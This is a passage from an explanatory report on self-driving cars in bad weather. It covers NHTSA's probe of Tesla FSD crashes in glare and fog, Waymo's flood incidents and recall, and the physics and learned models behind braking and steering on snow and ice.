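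In ordinary training recordings, a bright, uniform patch is usually sky, a pale wall or bare road, so the network learns that such patches contain no vehicles. It will therefore tend to give a patch of glare a high score for "empty".

Better calibration wouldn't necessarily solve this. If the road ahead is empty in 99% of frames, then 99% is the correct probability for an image that contains no information. A planner can't distinguish this 99% from one based on a clear view of the road. It needs a separate estimate of how far the cameras can see, and it has to treat the road beyond that distance as possibly occupied.

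### An update that might have affected three crashes

Tesla built its degradation detector in 2021, when it began removing radar from its cars. It reported the Arizona death to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash, and began developing an improved detector the next day. As of March 2026, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the improved detector or which cars had it.

Tesla's own analysis is that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been in the cars at the time. This is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, and it suggests that the update would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA opened the engineering analysis with a second summary, which has the same date and title and extends the agency's concerns to the updated detector.

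The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

NHTSA's investigation covers only reduced visibility that the vehicle can't clear. The agency notes that wipers can clear general rain and headlights can clear darkness. Yet AAA's test cars drifted over lane markings with their wipers running, and the networks tested on ACDC did worst at night. We would therefore learn little from a recall or a clean result about how FSD performs on a dark, wet road.

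### "Radar Saves Us"

NHTSA's request of 2 July 2026 contains 24 numbered questions. The question that drew the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had handed over earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to changes in the degradation detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and asks for the emails, test records and reports behind it.

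Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects what cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the title, but the contents aren't public. The document could be a study of the whole fleet, or one engineer's argument for keeping radar after the company had decided to drop it.

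Radar would probably have helped more in some of these crashes than in others. Its speed readings are most useful for detecting moving vehicles, and some of the vehicles that FSD lost track of may have been moving. An older car radar might have missed the Toyota in Arizona, which had stopped, because the software for those radars often filtered out stationary echoes to avoid braking for signs and bridges.

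NHTSA's other questions could produce more useful evidence. The agency asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would make it possible to work out a safe speed for each condition. NHTSA also asks how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage, and how much time passed between the last visibility alert and the impact in each crash.

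### Counting photons

Tesla's main technical answer to glare is what it calls "direct photon-counting", which it described on an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the loss of performance in glare. NHTSA has asked how it works, which cars have it and whether it would have helped in each crash.

The name probably means that the network receives the sensor's raw brightness values instead of a processed picture. This could help considerably, because processing reduces the 4,096 brightness levels of a typical raw image to 256. A person and the sky behind her may have slightly different raw values but appear equally white in the processed picture.

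But raw values can't help once a pixel has reached its limit. Glare also adds random noise, because light arrives unevenly. If a pixel collects N photons on average, its count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. Suppose sunlight scattered by the windscreen adds 10,000 photons to every pixel, and a pedestrian and the road behind her differ by only 50 photons per pixel. The random variation is 100, twice the difference. Averaging over 100 neighbouring pixels reduces the variation to 10, so the software can pick out a nearby pedestrian again, but a distant one covers too few pixels for this to work.

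Even if photon-counting works as well as Tesla claims, it addresses only one of the three failures. Basenor's *How Tesla FSD Sees Through Extreme Glare Better Than You Can*, a generally favourable article on a vendor's blog, points out that the technique improves what the cameras detect, while NHTSA is mainly asking what happens when they fail anyway.

### Since August 2026

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. A week before, the company asked for more time on eight questions, and NHTSA extended the deadline for those to 23 September, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). They include the questions on "Radar Saves Us", photon-counting and the details of each crash. Answers to the questions on detection distances and the softened alert were still due on 12 August.

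As of early December 2026, neither Tesla's answers nor a decision by NHTSA appears to be public. The answers may remain unpublished. Tesla requested confidential treatment for all of an earlier response, so no public version of it exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

Tesla has kept changing the software. Release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7* list smoother recovery from degraded operation and an alert for residue on the inside of the windscreen that may block the front camera. According to release notes cited in Basenor's *Tesla FSD Low Light Performance Is Turning Heads*, a later version should understand low-visibility scenes better and have a 20% faster reaction time.

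Version 15 followed in November. 纯电星球News (2026) reports in *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍* that Tesla promises 25 times better handling of safety-critical situations, better detection of standing water and more natural speeds in bad weather. Schock (2026) points out in *Tesla FSD v15 startet* that Tesla has given no evidence for the factor of 25 and that hardly any cars had the new version at the time.

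Version 15 also has a new display, "Reality View", which combines the camera images into a 3D scene and uses generative AI to fill the gaps. *特斯拉FSD V15再现神操作，能看穿浓雾，还原路况* (极果, 2026) describes an owner's test in which the display showed a foggy road without the fog. The source is weak, but the possibility matters for an investigation about warnings, because a clear, partly invented image could hide poor camera visibility that a murky camera image would show the driver.

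In November, three more fatal crashes came to light in which drivers reportedly had FSD or Tesla's older Autopilot engaged (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). No evidence so far connects them to poor visibility, but redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn.

### Tesla's case

In messages that Electrek published, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the removal of radar. He argued that vision had become so good that radar added more noise than information, and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. He conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. The research radar used for K-Radar in 2022, a year after Tesla's decision, suggests that this reason was already weakening.

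Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed a separate investigation of 695,000 Teslas for unexpected braking on the day it sent the information request, citing a low demonstrated hazard. But Basenor's *NHTSA Closes 2022 Tesla Phantom Braking Probe* reports that NHTSA saw the switch to cameras alone as a likely contributor to the braking. If so, removing radar may have caused some of the braking for false alarms that Musk expected it to prevent.

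Tesla can also point out that FSD requires an attentive driver to take over when the cameras fail. This is a fair description of a Level 2 system, but the safeguard depends on drivers knowing that they must take over. In its request, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla or Musk and asks whether they overstate what FSD can do. In one, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Tesla in 2025 that a new feature might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. Even an attentive driver may be unable to help in strong glare, which blinds people as well as cameras.

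Tesla's broadest argument is that FSD is much safer overall than human driving. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the statistics behind this claim misleading and incomplete. Tesla could have a poor record in fog even if its overall figure were sound, and the same is true of Waymo.

### What nine crashes can and can't establish

Nine crashes show that the failure has happened more than once, in conditions that many drivers face. To work out how often it happens, NHTSA would also need to know how far FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust.

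If FSD has driven 10 billion miles, 0.1% of them in such conditions, nine crashes amount to 0.9 per million miles in those conditions. If the share was 1%, the rate is 0.09. Nine crashes could also plausibly come from a true average of anywhere from about 4 to 17 over the same distance. Nobody has a matching rate for human drivers in the same conditions, so it isn't clear whether either rate would be good or bad.

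The crash count reflects the drivers as well as the software. If drivers took over in time in 99 of 100 cases where FSD failed to cope, nine crashes would mean 900 failures. In a driverless car with the same software, nobody could take over in the other 891 cases, so a low crash rate under supervision wouldn't show that the software could drive alone.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would replace the invented 10 billion with a real number. But the agency asked only for mileage since July 2024, after the Arizona crash, and not for a breakdown by weather.

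## Waymo cars and flooded roads

In the Tesla crashes, the software failed to detect a hazard or failed to warn the driver in time. On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, detected a flooded stretch of road but still drove into it.

### A car that slowed down but didn't stop

An empty Waymo car came to a flooded road in San Antonio at night, in heavy rain. The road had a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, and the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car into Salado Creek, and Waymo spent most of a Friday getting it out, according to GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. About two weeks earlier, floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo car in the city, as Clayton (2026) reports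 in *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service*. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

Better detection of water wouldn't have been enough to prevent this. The software already had the information that the road might be impassable, and the car kept going. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, but in a flood it helps only if the car then stops.

The phrase "potentially untraversable" is vague, though, and could mean that the software put the chance of deep water at 2% or at 90%. Estimating depth is also part of perception, so the perception system may have detected the water but failed to judge how deep it was. Waymo left the form's "description of the cause" blank, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision came from a learned planner or a hand-written rule. The event is therefore good evidence of a bad driving decision, but weaker evidence against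 learned decision-making in particular.

### Why depth is hard to measure

A difference of 20 cm in depth can determine whether a car gets through. A car weighing 2.2 tonnes, roughly as much as the Jaguars in Waymo's San Antonio fleet, would float in about 46 cm of water if its floor were 15 cm above the road and 7 square metres in area. Every 10 cm of water above the floor supports about 700 kg.

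A current can move the car before it floats. In 40 cm of water, only 450 kg rests on the tyres, which can resist a sideways force of about 1,800 newtons if the friction coefficient is 0.4. A current of 2 metres per second, a slow jogging pace, pushes on the submerged side of the car with about 2,250 newtons, so the car slides. In 20 cm of water, the same current pushes with about 450 newtons, and the tyres can resist more than 7,000.

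From a distance, a camera facing floodwater mostly records reflections of the sky or the buildings opposite. If the camera is 2 metres above the road and the water is 30 metres ahead, flat water reflects about two thirds of the light that strikes it at the camera's viewing angle. Mud hides most of what lies underneath. At night, the water reflects the headlight beams away from the car, so a flooded stretch can look like dark asphalt.

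Flat water also reflects most of a lidar pulse forward. The lidar then detects nothing there, or, if the pulse hits a parked car beyond the water and returns by the same route, it detects a second, upside-down car below the road. These gaps and mirror images can reveal that water is present, but not how deep it is. Radar is as poor at measuring the speed of water flowing across the road as it is at measuring the speed of a crossing pedestrian.

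A stored map that includes the height of the road can help the software estimate the water's depth. The software finds where the water begins and calculates how far the road drops below that level. On a 2% slope, however, an error of 5 metres in locating the water's edge changes the estimated depth by 10 cm. The estimate can also be wrong when the water is flowing fast, because the surface isn't level and the water may have washed away part of the road.

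A driver can also judge the water's depth by how far it comes up the wheels of other cars. Waymo's software could do this too, but only when another car is already in the water.

Deep water is also rare in driving recordings. People often drive through shallow water, so a planner would learn from most examples to slow down and continue. Engineers can't easily balance these with recordings of cars entering deep water, because making them destroys the car. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, expects Waymo to need more simulation and a lot more driving to collect the data, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

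### Whether to stop

Stopping in a fast lane is dangerous too. On a wet road, a driver following at 64 km/h with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds needs about 68 metres to stop. If spray and darkness hide the stationary Waymo until the driver is 50 metres away, they hit it at 42 km/h. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, gives the driver behind more time, but the Waymo would need to detect the water about 89 metres ahead.

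The table sets out reasonable choices for a car like the one above. It is an illustration, not Waymo's policy.

| Water | Speed limit | Traffic behind | Reasonable choice | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 cm, still | 25 mph | Any | Slow down and drive through | Hidden pothole or open manhole |
| Under 10 cm, still | 40 mph | Any | Slow down early and drive through | Tyres lose grip on the water |
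| Depth unknown | 25 mph | Any | Stop short and turn round | Car blocks a lane |
| Depth unknown | 40 mph | None | Stop short and turn round | A later driver hits the stationary car |
| Depth unknown | 40 mph | Close | Brake gently with hazard lights on, then pull off or stop short | Crash from behind |
| Over 30 cm, or flowing fast | Any | Any | Stop short, braking hard if necessary | Crash from behind |

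Traffic affects how the car should stop more than whether it should. On these assumptions, the San Antonio car should have stopped whether its software had estimated the water's depth correctly or not at all.

A planner that compares expected harms should stop when the probability of deep water exceeds S / D, where S is the expected harm from stopping and D is the harm from driving into deep water. Suppose driving into deep water is 100 times as harmful as stopping, so the threshold is 1%, and 2% of flooded stretches are too deep. If the car can't tell which ones are too deep, it stops at every one, including 49 passable stretches for each dangerous one. If close traffic makes stopping five times as harmful, the threshold rises to 5% and the car drives into all of them. A better estimate of depth can reduce both unnecessary stops and drives into deep water, whereas changing the threshold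 reduces one by increasing the other.

### Recall 26E026

On the day of the San Antonio event, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, every Waymo that can drive without a human driver using the company's fifth- or sixth-generation driving system. According to the recall, these cars may slow but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

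As an interim remedy, Waymo has added weather-related controls and changed the cars' maps. Waymo says these measures limit access to higher-speed roads where flash flooding might occur, according to TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*. Because Waymo owns all the cars, it could apply the restrictions to the whole fleet on the same day, without waiting for individual owners to bring them in.

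The number of cars that drive into floods depends on how often they meet one and how often they then fail to stop. The restrictions reduce only how often they meet one. Suppose a fleet would meet 100 floods a year and drive into 20 of them. If the restrictions keep it away from 90, it would still drive into 2 of the other 10, because the cars are no better at stopping.

NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), requires Waymo to file an amended report describing a permanent fix. As of early December 2026, neither the amended report nor a permanent fix appears to be public. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, on a later Waymo recall for freeway construction zones, does describe a software remedy.

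### Atlanta floods before the warning

The restrictions failed in Atlanta a month after the San Antonio event. On 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo got stuck in floodwater. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before any of the company's own triggers took effect. Debris had clogged the storm drains, which a rainfall forecast wouldn't show. The flood also submerged several ordinary cars.

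Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that one of its cars needed recovery and that the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. An AJC videographer, Rachael Knudsen, was in a Waymo that got stuck three times, and her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car first pulled over into a flooded church car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for 5 to 10 minutes and got out by itself. Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while other cars were getting through on the left. An agent had to reverse it out again.

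Knudsen couldn't observe what the software had detected, but a car that enters a flood at normal speed probably hasn't detected the water or has badly underestimated it. Choosing the deeper lane could be a mistake in either perception or planning. Her trip suggests that Waymo cars can fail to recognise a flood or how serious it is, as well as failing to stop for water they have recognised, as in San Antonio.

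Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston while San Antonio was still closed. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports six cities, one more than these five. AJC (2026) reported that Waymo had reopened all the cities it had paused by the end of the following week. San Antonio had been without service for about five weeks. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, called the return premature and argued that companies should first have to demonstrate safe driving in bad weather. Her work gives her an interest in the question, but Waymo had announced no permanent fix when it reopened.

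### San Francisco in November

On the morning of 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets across San Francisco. At about 10:20, water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street and had flooded two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that drivers could still use. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) includes a video by a bystander, Julia Daniel, who complained to the company that its car was blocking the shallowest of the flooded lanes.

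At about the same time, a passenger, Edward Frazer, posted that he had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo between North Beach and Mission Bay. He said the car had pulled over more than ten times and he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff. He had taken about 500 rides with the company and called this one by far the worst.

These cars seem to have made the opposite error from the one in San Antonio, which didn't stop when it should have. By Daniel's account, the car on Oak Street stopped where it could have continued. This would fit a planner that had become more cautious without becoming better at judging depth, although Waymo hasn't confirmed such a change. Other cars may have had different problems. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, lists a second car as disabled at another junction but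 doesn't give the cause.

Stopping is safer than driving into a creek, but a stationary car can cause harm if it holds up an ambulance or forces other drivers into deeper water. Each stop also creates work for remote staff, and a storm can stop many cars at once. Frazer's car pulled over about seven times an hour. If 100 cars did the same and each stop took five minutes of an agent's time, the stops would keep about 56 agents constantly busy. A support team that is large enough on a dry day could therefore be too small in a storm.

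Waymo paused the service at around 11 a.m. It said it had tracked the storm in advance and already reduced its fleet. At 10:35, firefighters also rescued two people stranded in their cars by floodwater elsewhere in the city. Nobody has published a rate at which human drivers get stuck in floods that we could compare with Waymo's.

Waymo began its next pause before the rain arrived. On Sunday 22 November, it announced that it would stop serving the Bay Area from 4 a.m. on Monday. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) quotes Waymo as citing "severe atmospheric river forecasts, historic King Tides, and public safety advisories". An atmospheric river is a long band of moist air that can bring days of rain. King tides are the year's highest tides and can keep storm drains from emptying into the sea.

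Waymo said it was acting "proactively", while the city had asked everyone to avoid nonessential travel. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that Waymo had agreed to pause and that the city appreciated the decision (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). His account suggests that the city had some part in the decision, which is compatible with Waymo's account. Lurie gave no end date, and *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) described the pause as indefinite.

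### Taking cars off the road as a safety measure

Pausing the service keeps cars from driving into floods, blocking lanes or stranding passengers. It also protects against failures that engineers haven't yet identified, as long as the forecast is right and the cars get off the road in time. On November 18, Waymo paused the service about 40 minutes after cars had got into trouble, but on November 23 it did so before the worst of the weather.

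Waymo had paused service because of a warning before, when San Francisco was under a flash flood warning on Christmas Day 2025 (Small, 2025, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*). But a warning usually covers a large area, while a flood may affect a single underpass. Suppose a city floods on 5 days a year and forecasters issue warnings on 20 days, including 4 of those 5. A company that pauses on every warning loses 16 days of service unnecessarily, and its cars are still on the road for the flood that had no warning. Some floods, such as those from burst water mains, have nothing to do with weather. AJC asked how a Waymo would respond to one, and the company didn't answer.

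When Waymo pauses service, riders may drive themselves or call a human driver, as Knudsen did after her Waymo got stuck. At the average rates given earlier, human drivers would have about three more injury crashes per million miles than Waymos. But those averages may not hold in a storm, and some people would stay home. We therefore can't tell whether a pause makes a city's roads safer overall, even if it clearly reduces the number of Waymos in floods.

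Pauses also make Waymo's crash record harder to compare with the human average, and fewer miles in heavy rain mean less evidence about how well the cars drive in it.

Smith called a pause the responsible choice in the short term, but argued that a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather because everyone else has to. This need is more pressing for a company that hopes to replace private cars than for one that supplements them. Testing can continue while passenger service is paused. When its San Antonio service was closed to riders, Waymo kept cars on the city's roads for validation tests with trained specialists on board.

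## Snow and ice: finding the road and keeping grip

A company can pause its robotaxis for a storm that lasts a day, but snow and ice can stay on the streets of Denver, Detroit or Toronto for weeks. A year-round service in these cities needs cars that can drive on snow and ice.

### Winter service in Denver, Detroit and Toronto

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company is preparing its cars for snow and ice. By October 2025, they had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less traction. Each car also shares what it finds with the rest of the fleet in its city. Waymo doesn't mention following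 distance, although a car needs a longer gap on a slippery road.

Those miles are useful for training but, like Waymo's estimated mileage in thick fog, far too few to show that the cars are safe.

Waymo began offering driverless rides to the public in Denver on 1 September 2026 and is adding riders gradually (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It isn't clear whether the Denver cars carry passengers when there is snow on the streets. The best clue is from California, where Waymo's approved conditions in August still excluded widespread snow or ice on the ground. That limit doesn't apply in Colorado, but Waymo uses the same driving software in both states.

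Waymo started testing cars without a human driver in downtown Detroit in October, according to *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026). Waymo is at an earlier stage in Toronto. Experts quoted in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) think Waymo can overcome the problems of snow, but only with more time and training data.

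WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis have also appeared in Detroit, and describes both companies' work there as testing. A Michigan winter will be a hard test of Tesla's reliance on cameras, because wet snow degraded the camera faster than the radar in the ROADVIEW recording described earlier.

Driverless cars now operate in cities that get plenty of snow, but public evidence doesn't establish that any of them carries passengers on snow-covered streets.

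The four-year, €9.7 million ROADVIEW project ended in August 2026. CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow* (2026) summarises the results. The project's Snowy Scenes dataset contains more than 22,000 samples, recorded by several sensors at once in real snow in Finland, while ACDC has about 1,000 snowy photographs from one camera. ROADVIEW's filter for false lidar echoes brought modest gains of about 5% in segmentation and up to 2% in object detection. The project also worked on estimating road grip and adjusting speed to the weather, but CCAM gives no figures for either.

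### How snow changes the road

Falling snow mainly interferes with the sensors. Lying snow changes the road itself, and better sensors solve only part of that problem.

Snow hides lane markings. Networks trained on clear days still label most of a snowy scene correctly, as the ACDC results showed, but the label "road" doesn't indicate where one lane ends and the next begins. A stored map can supply the missing lines, but human drivers tend to follow the tyre tracks of earlier cars, which may run across two painted lanes. A self-driving car that kept to its mapped lane would then be out of line with the traffic around it. It might also have its left wheels on bare asphalt and its right wheels on snow, in which case hard braking would pull it to the left.

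Snowbanks make the map wrong by narrowing the road. If ploughs leave a bank 1.2 metres wide on each side of a street that is 7 metres wide between its kerbs, 4.6 metres remain. Two cars that are each 2.1 metres wide, including mirrors, could pass with only 40 cm to spare in total, so drivers take turns. A planner that relies on the map would still plan for two normal lanes.

A snowbank can also cause an error in a car's estimated position. Suppose the software estimates the car's sideways position from the average mismatch between lidar points and the map, and a fifth of the points fall on a snowbank one metre nearer than the wall behind it. The estimate is then 20 cm off. Engineers can reduce this error by discarding points that fit badly, or by relying on features above the snow, such as signs and upper walls. The Örebro researchers' localization still worked in heavy snowfall with a clear-weather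 map.

Snow also changes the shape of familiar objects, and Hughes notes that snow-covered objects can be hard to detect. A parked car under 30 cm of snow has no visible windows, wheels or lights, so a detector might treat it as part of a snowbank. Pedestrians look normal, but they walk in the road when snow blocks the pavement. If a predictor has learned that people in the road are usually crossing it, it may predict that a woman walking along the tyre tracks will step out of the way.

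### Braking and turning on ice

Even a car that detects everything correctly has to stay within the limits of its tyres. The friction coefficient μ is the largest force a tyre can exert along the road divided by the weight pressing it down. A car on level ground therefore can't brake or turn with an acceleration greater than μg. The table applies the earlier stopping formula to a car at 50 km/h.

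| Friction | Typical surface | Braking only | With a 0.5-second reaction | With a 1.5-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Good dry asphalt | 12 m | 19 m | 33 m |
| 0.3 | Packed snow | 33 m | 40 m | 54 m |
| 0.1 | Slippery ice | 98 m | 105 m | 119 m |

A self-driving car that reacts a second sooner than a person stops 14 metres shorter on every surface. This cuts the total stopping distance by 42% on dry asphalt but by only 12% on ice. Ice therefore removes much of the benefit of quick reactions, which are one of a self-driving car's main advantages over people.

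Downhill slopes lengthen the stopping distance further. On a 6% slope with a friction coefficient of 0.1, gravity cancels more than half of the available braking, and the car needs about 246 metres to stop after the brakes engage. On a 10% slope with the same friction, the brakes can't stop the car.

Friction also limits how fast a car can take a bend. The highest possible speed is √(μgr), where r is the radius. On a bend with a 50-metre radius, that is 71 km/h at a friction of 0.8, 44 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.1. Braking and turning share the same grip, so a car can't do both at full strength. At 40 km/h on that bend with a friction of 0.3, turning leaves only 54% of the car's straight-line braking, compared with 95% on dry asphalt.

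The gap to the vehicle in front has to allow for differences in tyres. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h on an icy road, and the front car has studded tyres that give it a friction coefficient of 0.3, while the one behind has only 0.2. If the front car brakes hard, the one behind needs a gap of 23 metres to avoid hitting it, even with a half-second reaction time, compared with 7 metres if their tyres had equal grip.

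### Measuring grip before the car needs it

A car that can detect 40 metres of clear road ahead and reacts in half a second can safely drive at about 50 km/h if the friction coefficient is 0.3, but only about 30 km/h if it is 0.1. The software needs the friction value in advance to choose between those speeds.

A car's motion shows the limit of its tyres' grip only when the tyres are close to that limit. If a car brakes gently at 1 metre per second squared, it uses a friction coefficient of about 0.1, so the road can provide at least that much, but the limit could be 0.15 or 0.8. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, describes this as the common problem of estimators based on vehicle dynamics.

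One workaround is to measure slip, the small difference between the speed of the tyre's surface and the speed of the car. A braking tyre always slips a little, and the amount of slip for a given force can vary with the surface. But a slip of 0.3% at 50 km/h is only 4 cm per second, which is easily lost in sensor noise. Ojala adds that the relationship between slip and friction doesn't always hold from one surface to another.

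Ojala's method, FrictionMap, uses recordings of completed drives. It finds the moments of high slip, calculates friction from the forces at those moments and estimates it statistically for the rest of the route. In simulation, FrictionMap was more accurate than common methods that estimate friction during the drive. Cars could share the results to warn others about slippery stretches. A map for real roads would also have to be recent, because a wet road may freeze within hours.

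Machine learning may help a car recognise a slippery road even while it is cruising. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026) describes two models trained on about 20 hours of driving on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow or ice. The models used signals that ordinary cars already record, such as wheel speeds and acceleration. One model recognised 92% of the samples from snow and ice and about 98% of those from dry or damp roads. The other recognised 89% and about 99%.

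These scores are probably too optimistic. Hariharan and colleagues cut each drive into overlapping windows, starting a new one every tenth of a second, and split the windows randomly between training and testing. Two neighbouring four-second windows share 97.5% of their data, so a model could have been tested on samples nearly identical to those it was trained on. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They also left out wet roads and slush, and their method of steadying the output delays detection by about three seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres.

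Even a simple warning of "snow or ice" would help some cars. Hariharan and colleagues say that current automatic emergency braking systems assume a dry road to avoid false alarms. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its system brakes at the last moment that would prevent a collision with a friction coefficient of 0.8. If the coefficient is actually 0.3, the car hits the obstacle at nearly 40 km/h.

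A camera can show the road surface before the tyres reach it, so Waymo's approach of combining camera images with measurements of tyre grip makes sense. But the software can't determine the exact friction just by recognising ice, because wet ice near its melting point is usually more slippery than very cold ice.

### Physics-based controllers and learned models

To keep the car on its planned path, a physics-based controller predicts the car's motion from equations that include quantities such as its mass, the distance between its axles and the friction of its tyres. Many researchers use these equations in model predictive control, in which software predicts where the car would go over the next second or so under different sequences of steering and braking commands. The software chooses the best sequence, carries out its first step and repeats the process from the car's new position, several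 times a second.

The method works badly if the friction value is wrong. In simulations for *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a controller tuned for asphalt overshot its path when the road changed to snow. One tuned for snow followed the path but drove cautiously throughout. A third controller, which estimated friction as it drove, took a short time to adjust its estimate and then followed the path well.

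*VLM-CASE* (2026) found a similar difference on snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2. Two controllers that ignored the snow each completed 6 of 18 runs and left the lane at every speed above the lowest. A third, which received the snowy road condition as an input, slowed before each bend and completed all 18. The researchers supplied that input, so the experiment shows how much knowing the surface helps but does not test how reliably a car can recognise it.

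A learned vehicle model replaces some or all of the equations with a network trained on recorded driving. The network predicts the car's motion, but the controller still chooses the commands, so this isn't imitation learning.

A network can adapt to changing grip without calculating a friction value if its input includes the last few moments of driving. The same turn of the steering wheel changes the car's direction less on ice than on asphalt, so the car's recent movements give information about the surface. But this works only if the car has just steered or braked hard enough for the difference to show. After a long, straight stretch, a learned model has as little information about grip as a physics-based one.

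### Experiments at the limit of grip

Stanford University's *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions* (2019) describes an early test of this idea by Nathan Spielberg and colleagues. They trained a network on 200,000 trajectories calculated from physics, then on recordings from a dry California racetrack and an icy test track near the Arctic Circle. On the dry track, a Volkswagen GTI performed about as well with the network as with a physics-based system, even though it had no explicit information about friction.

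In simulation, the network did better than the physics model on low-friction surfaces, particularly when the surfaces were mixed. In a later talk, *Leveraging ML for Vehicle Control in Academia and Industry*, Spielberg (2022) noted that the physics model for the combined data used an average set of parameters. Such a model fits neither surface well, so part of the network's advantage came from being compared with a model that couldn't adapt.

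Spielberg (2021), in *Leveraging learning for vehicle control at the limits of handling*, made a fairer comparison by using the network in model predictive control. The network did as well as or better than a physics model tuned for the particular track, on both high-friction and low-friction surfaces. But it made its predictions with complete certainty, even in situations for which it had no training data. Spielberg therefore trained a network to estimate the uncertainty of these predictions, so that the controller could avoid situations where they were unreliable.

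Other researchers have kept more of the physics. Djeumou, Goh and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models*, replaced only the tyre equations in an existing controller. They used a modified Toyota Supra and made it drift, which means driving through a bend with the rear tyres sliding. Their faster model calculates the tyre force F from the slip z:

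F = a₁ + a₂ exp(−a₃|z|) tanh(a₄(z − a₅))

Small networks calculate a₁ to a₅ from the car's speed, rotation and other measurements. The tanh part makes the force rise and level off as slip increases, and the exponential part makes it fall again once the tyre slides. The curve therefore keeps roughly the shape that engineers expect of a real tyre whatever the data, whereas a curve from an unrestricted network might not.

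The researchers then fitted different rear tyres, and a driver spent about three minutes recording new data. Training took less than 15 seconds. With the learned model, the car drifted round a figure of eight about as well as before. With the physics-based tyre model, the safety driver stopped the run because the car was straying too far from its path. The learned model had an advantage because the researchers hadn't adjusted the physics-based one to the new tyres. But the learned model had also been much more accurate on the original tyres, for which the physics-based model had been tuned. All the training data for the original tyres came from similar summer weather, so the experiment provides little evidence about driving on ice.

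A Stanford experiment suggests that a learned model can perform worse in conditions that are rare in its training data. Broadbent, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Tire Force Modeling for Automated Drifting*, compared a learned and a physics-based model of the front tyres on another drifting Supra. With the learned model, the car strayed 55% less from its path during the steady drift, but as the drift began, its speed errors were 49% larger and its errors in sliding angle 31% larger. Less than 5% of the half-hour of training data came from that early phase. Broadbent and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may be the reason, although small timing errors in the data could also explain it. The start of a slide is probably more important for road safety, because a car can still prevent a spin at that point.

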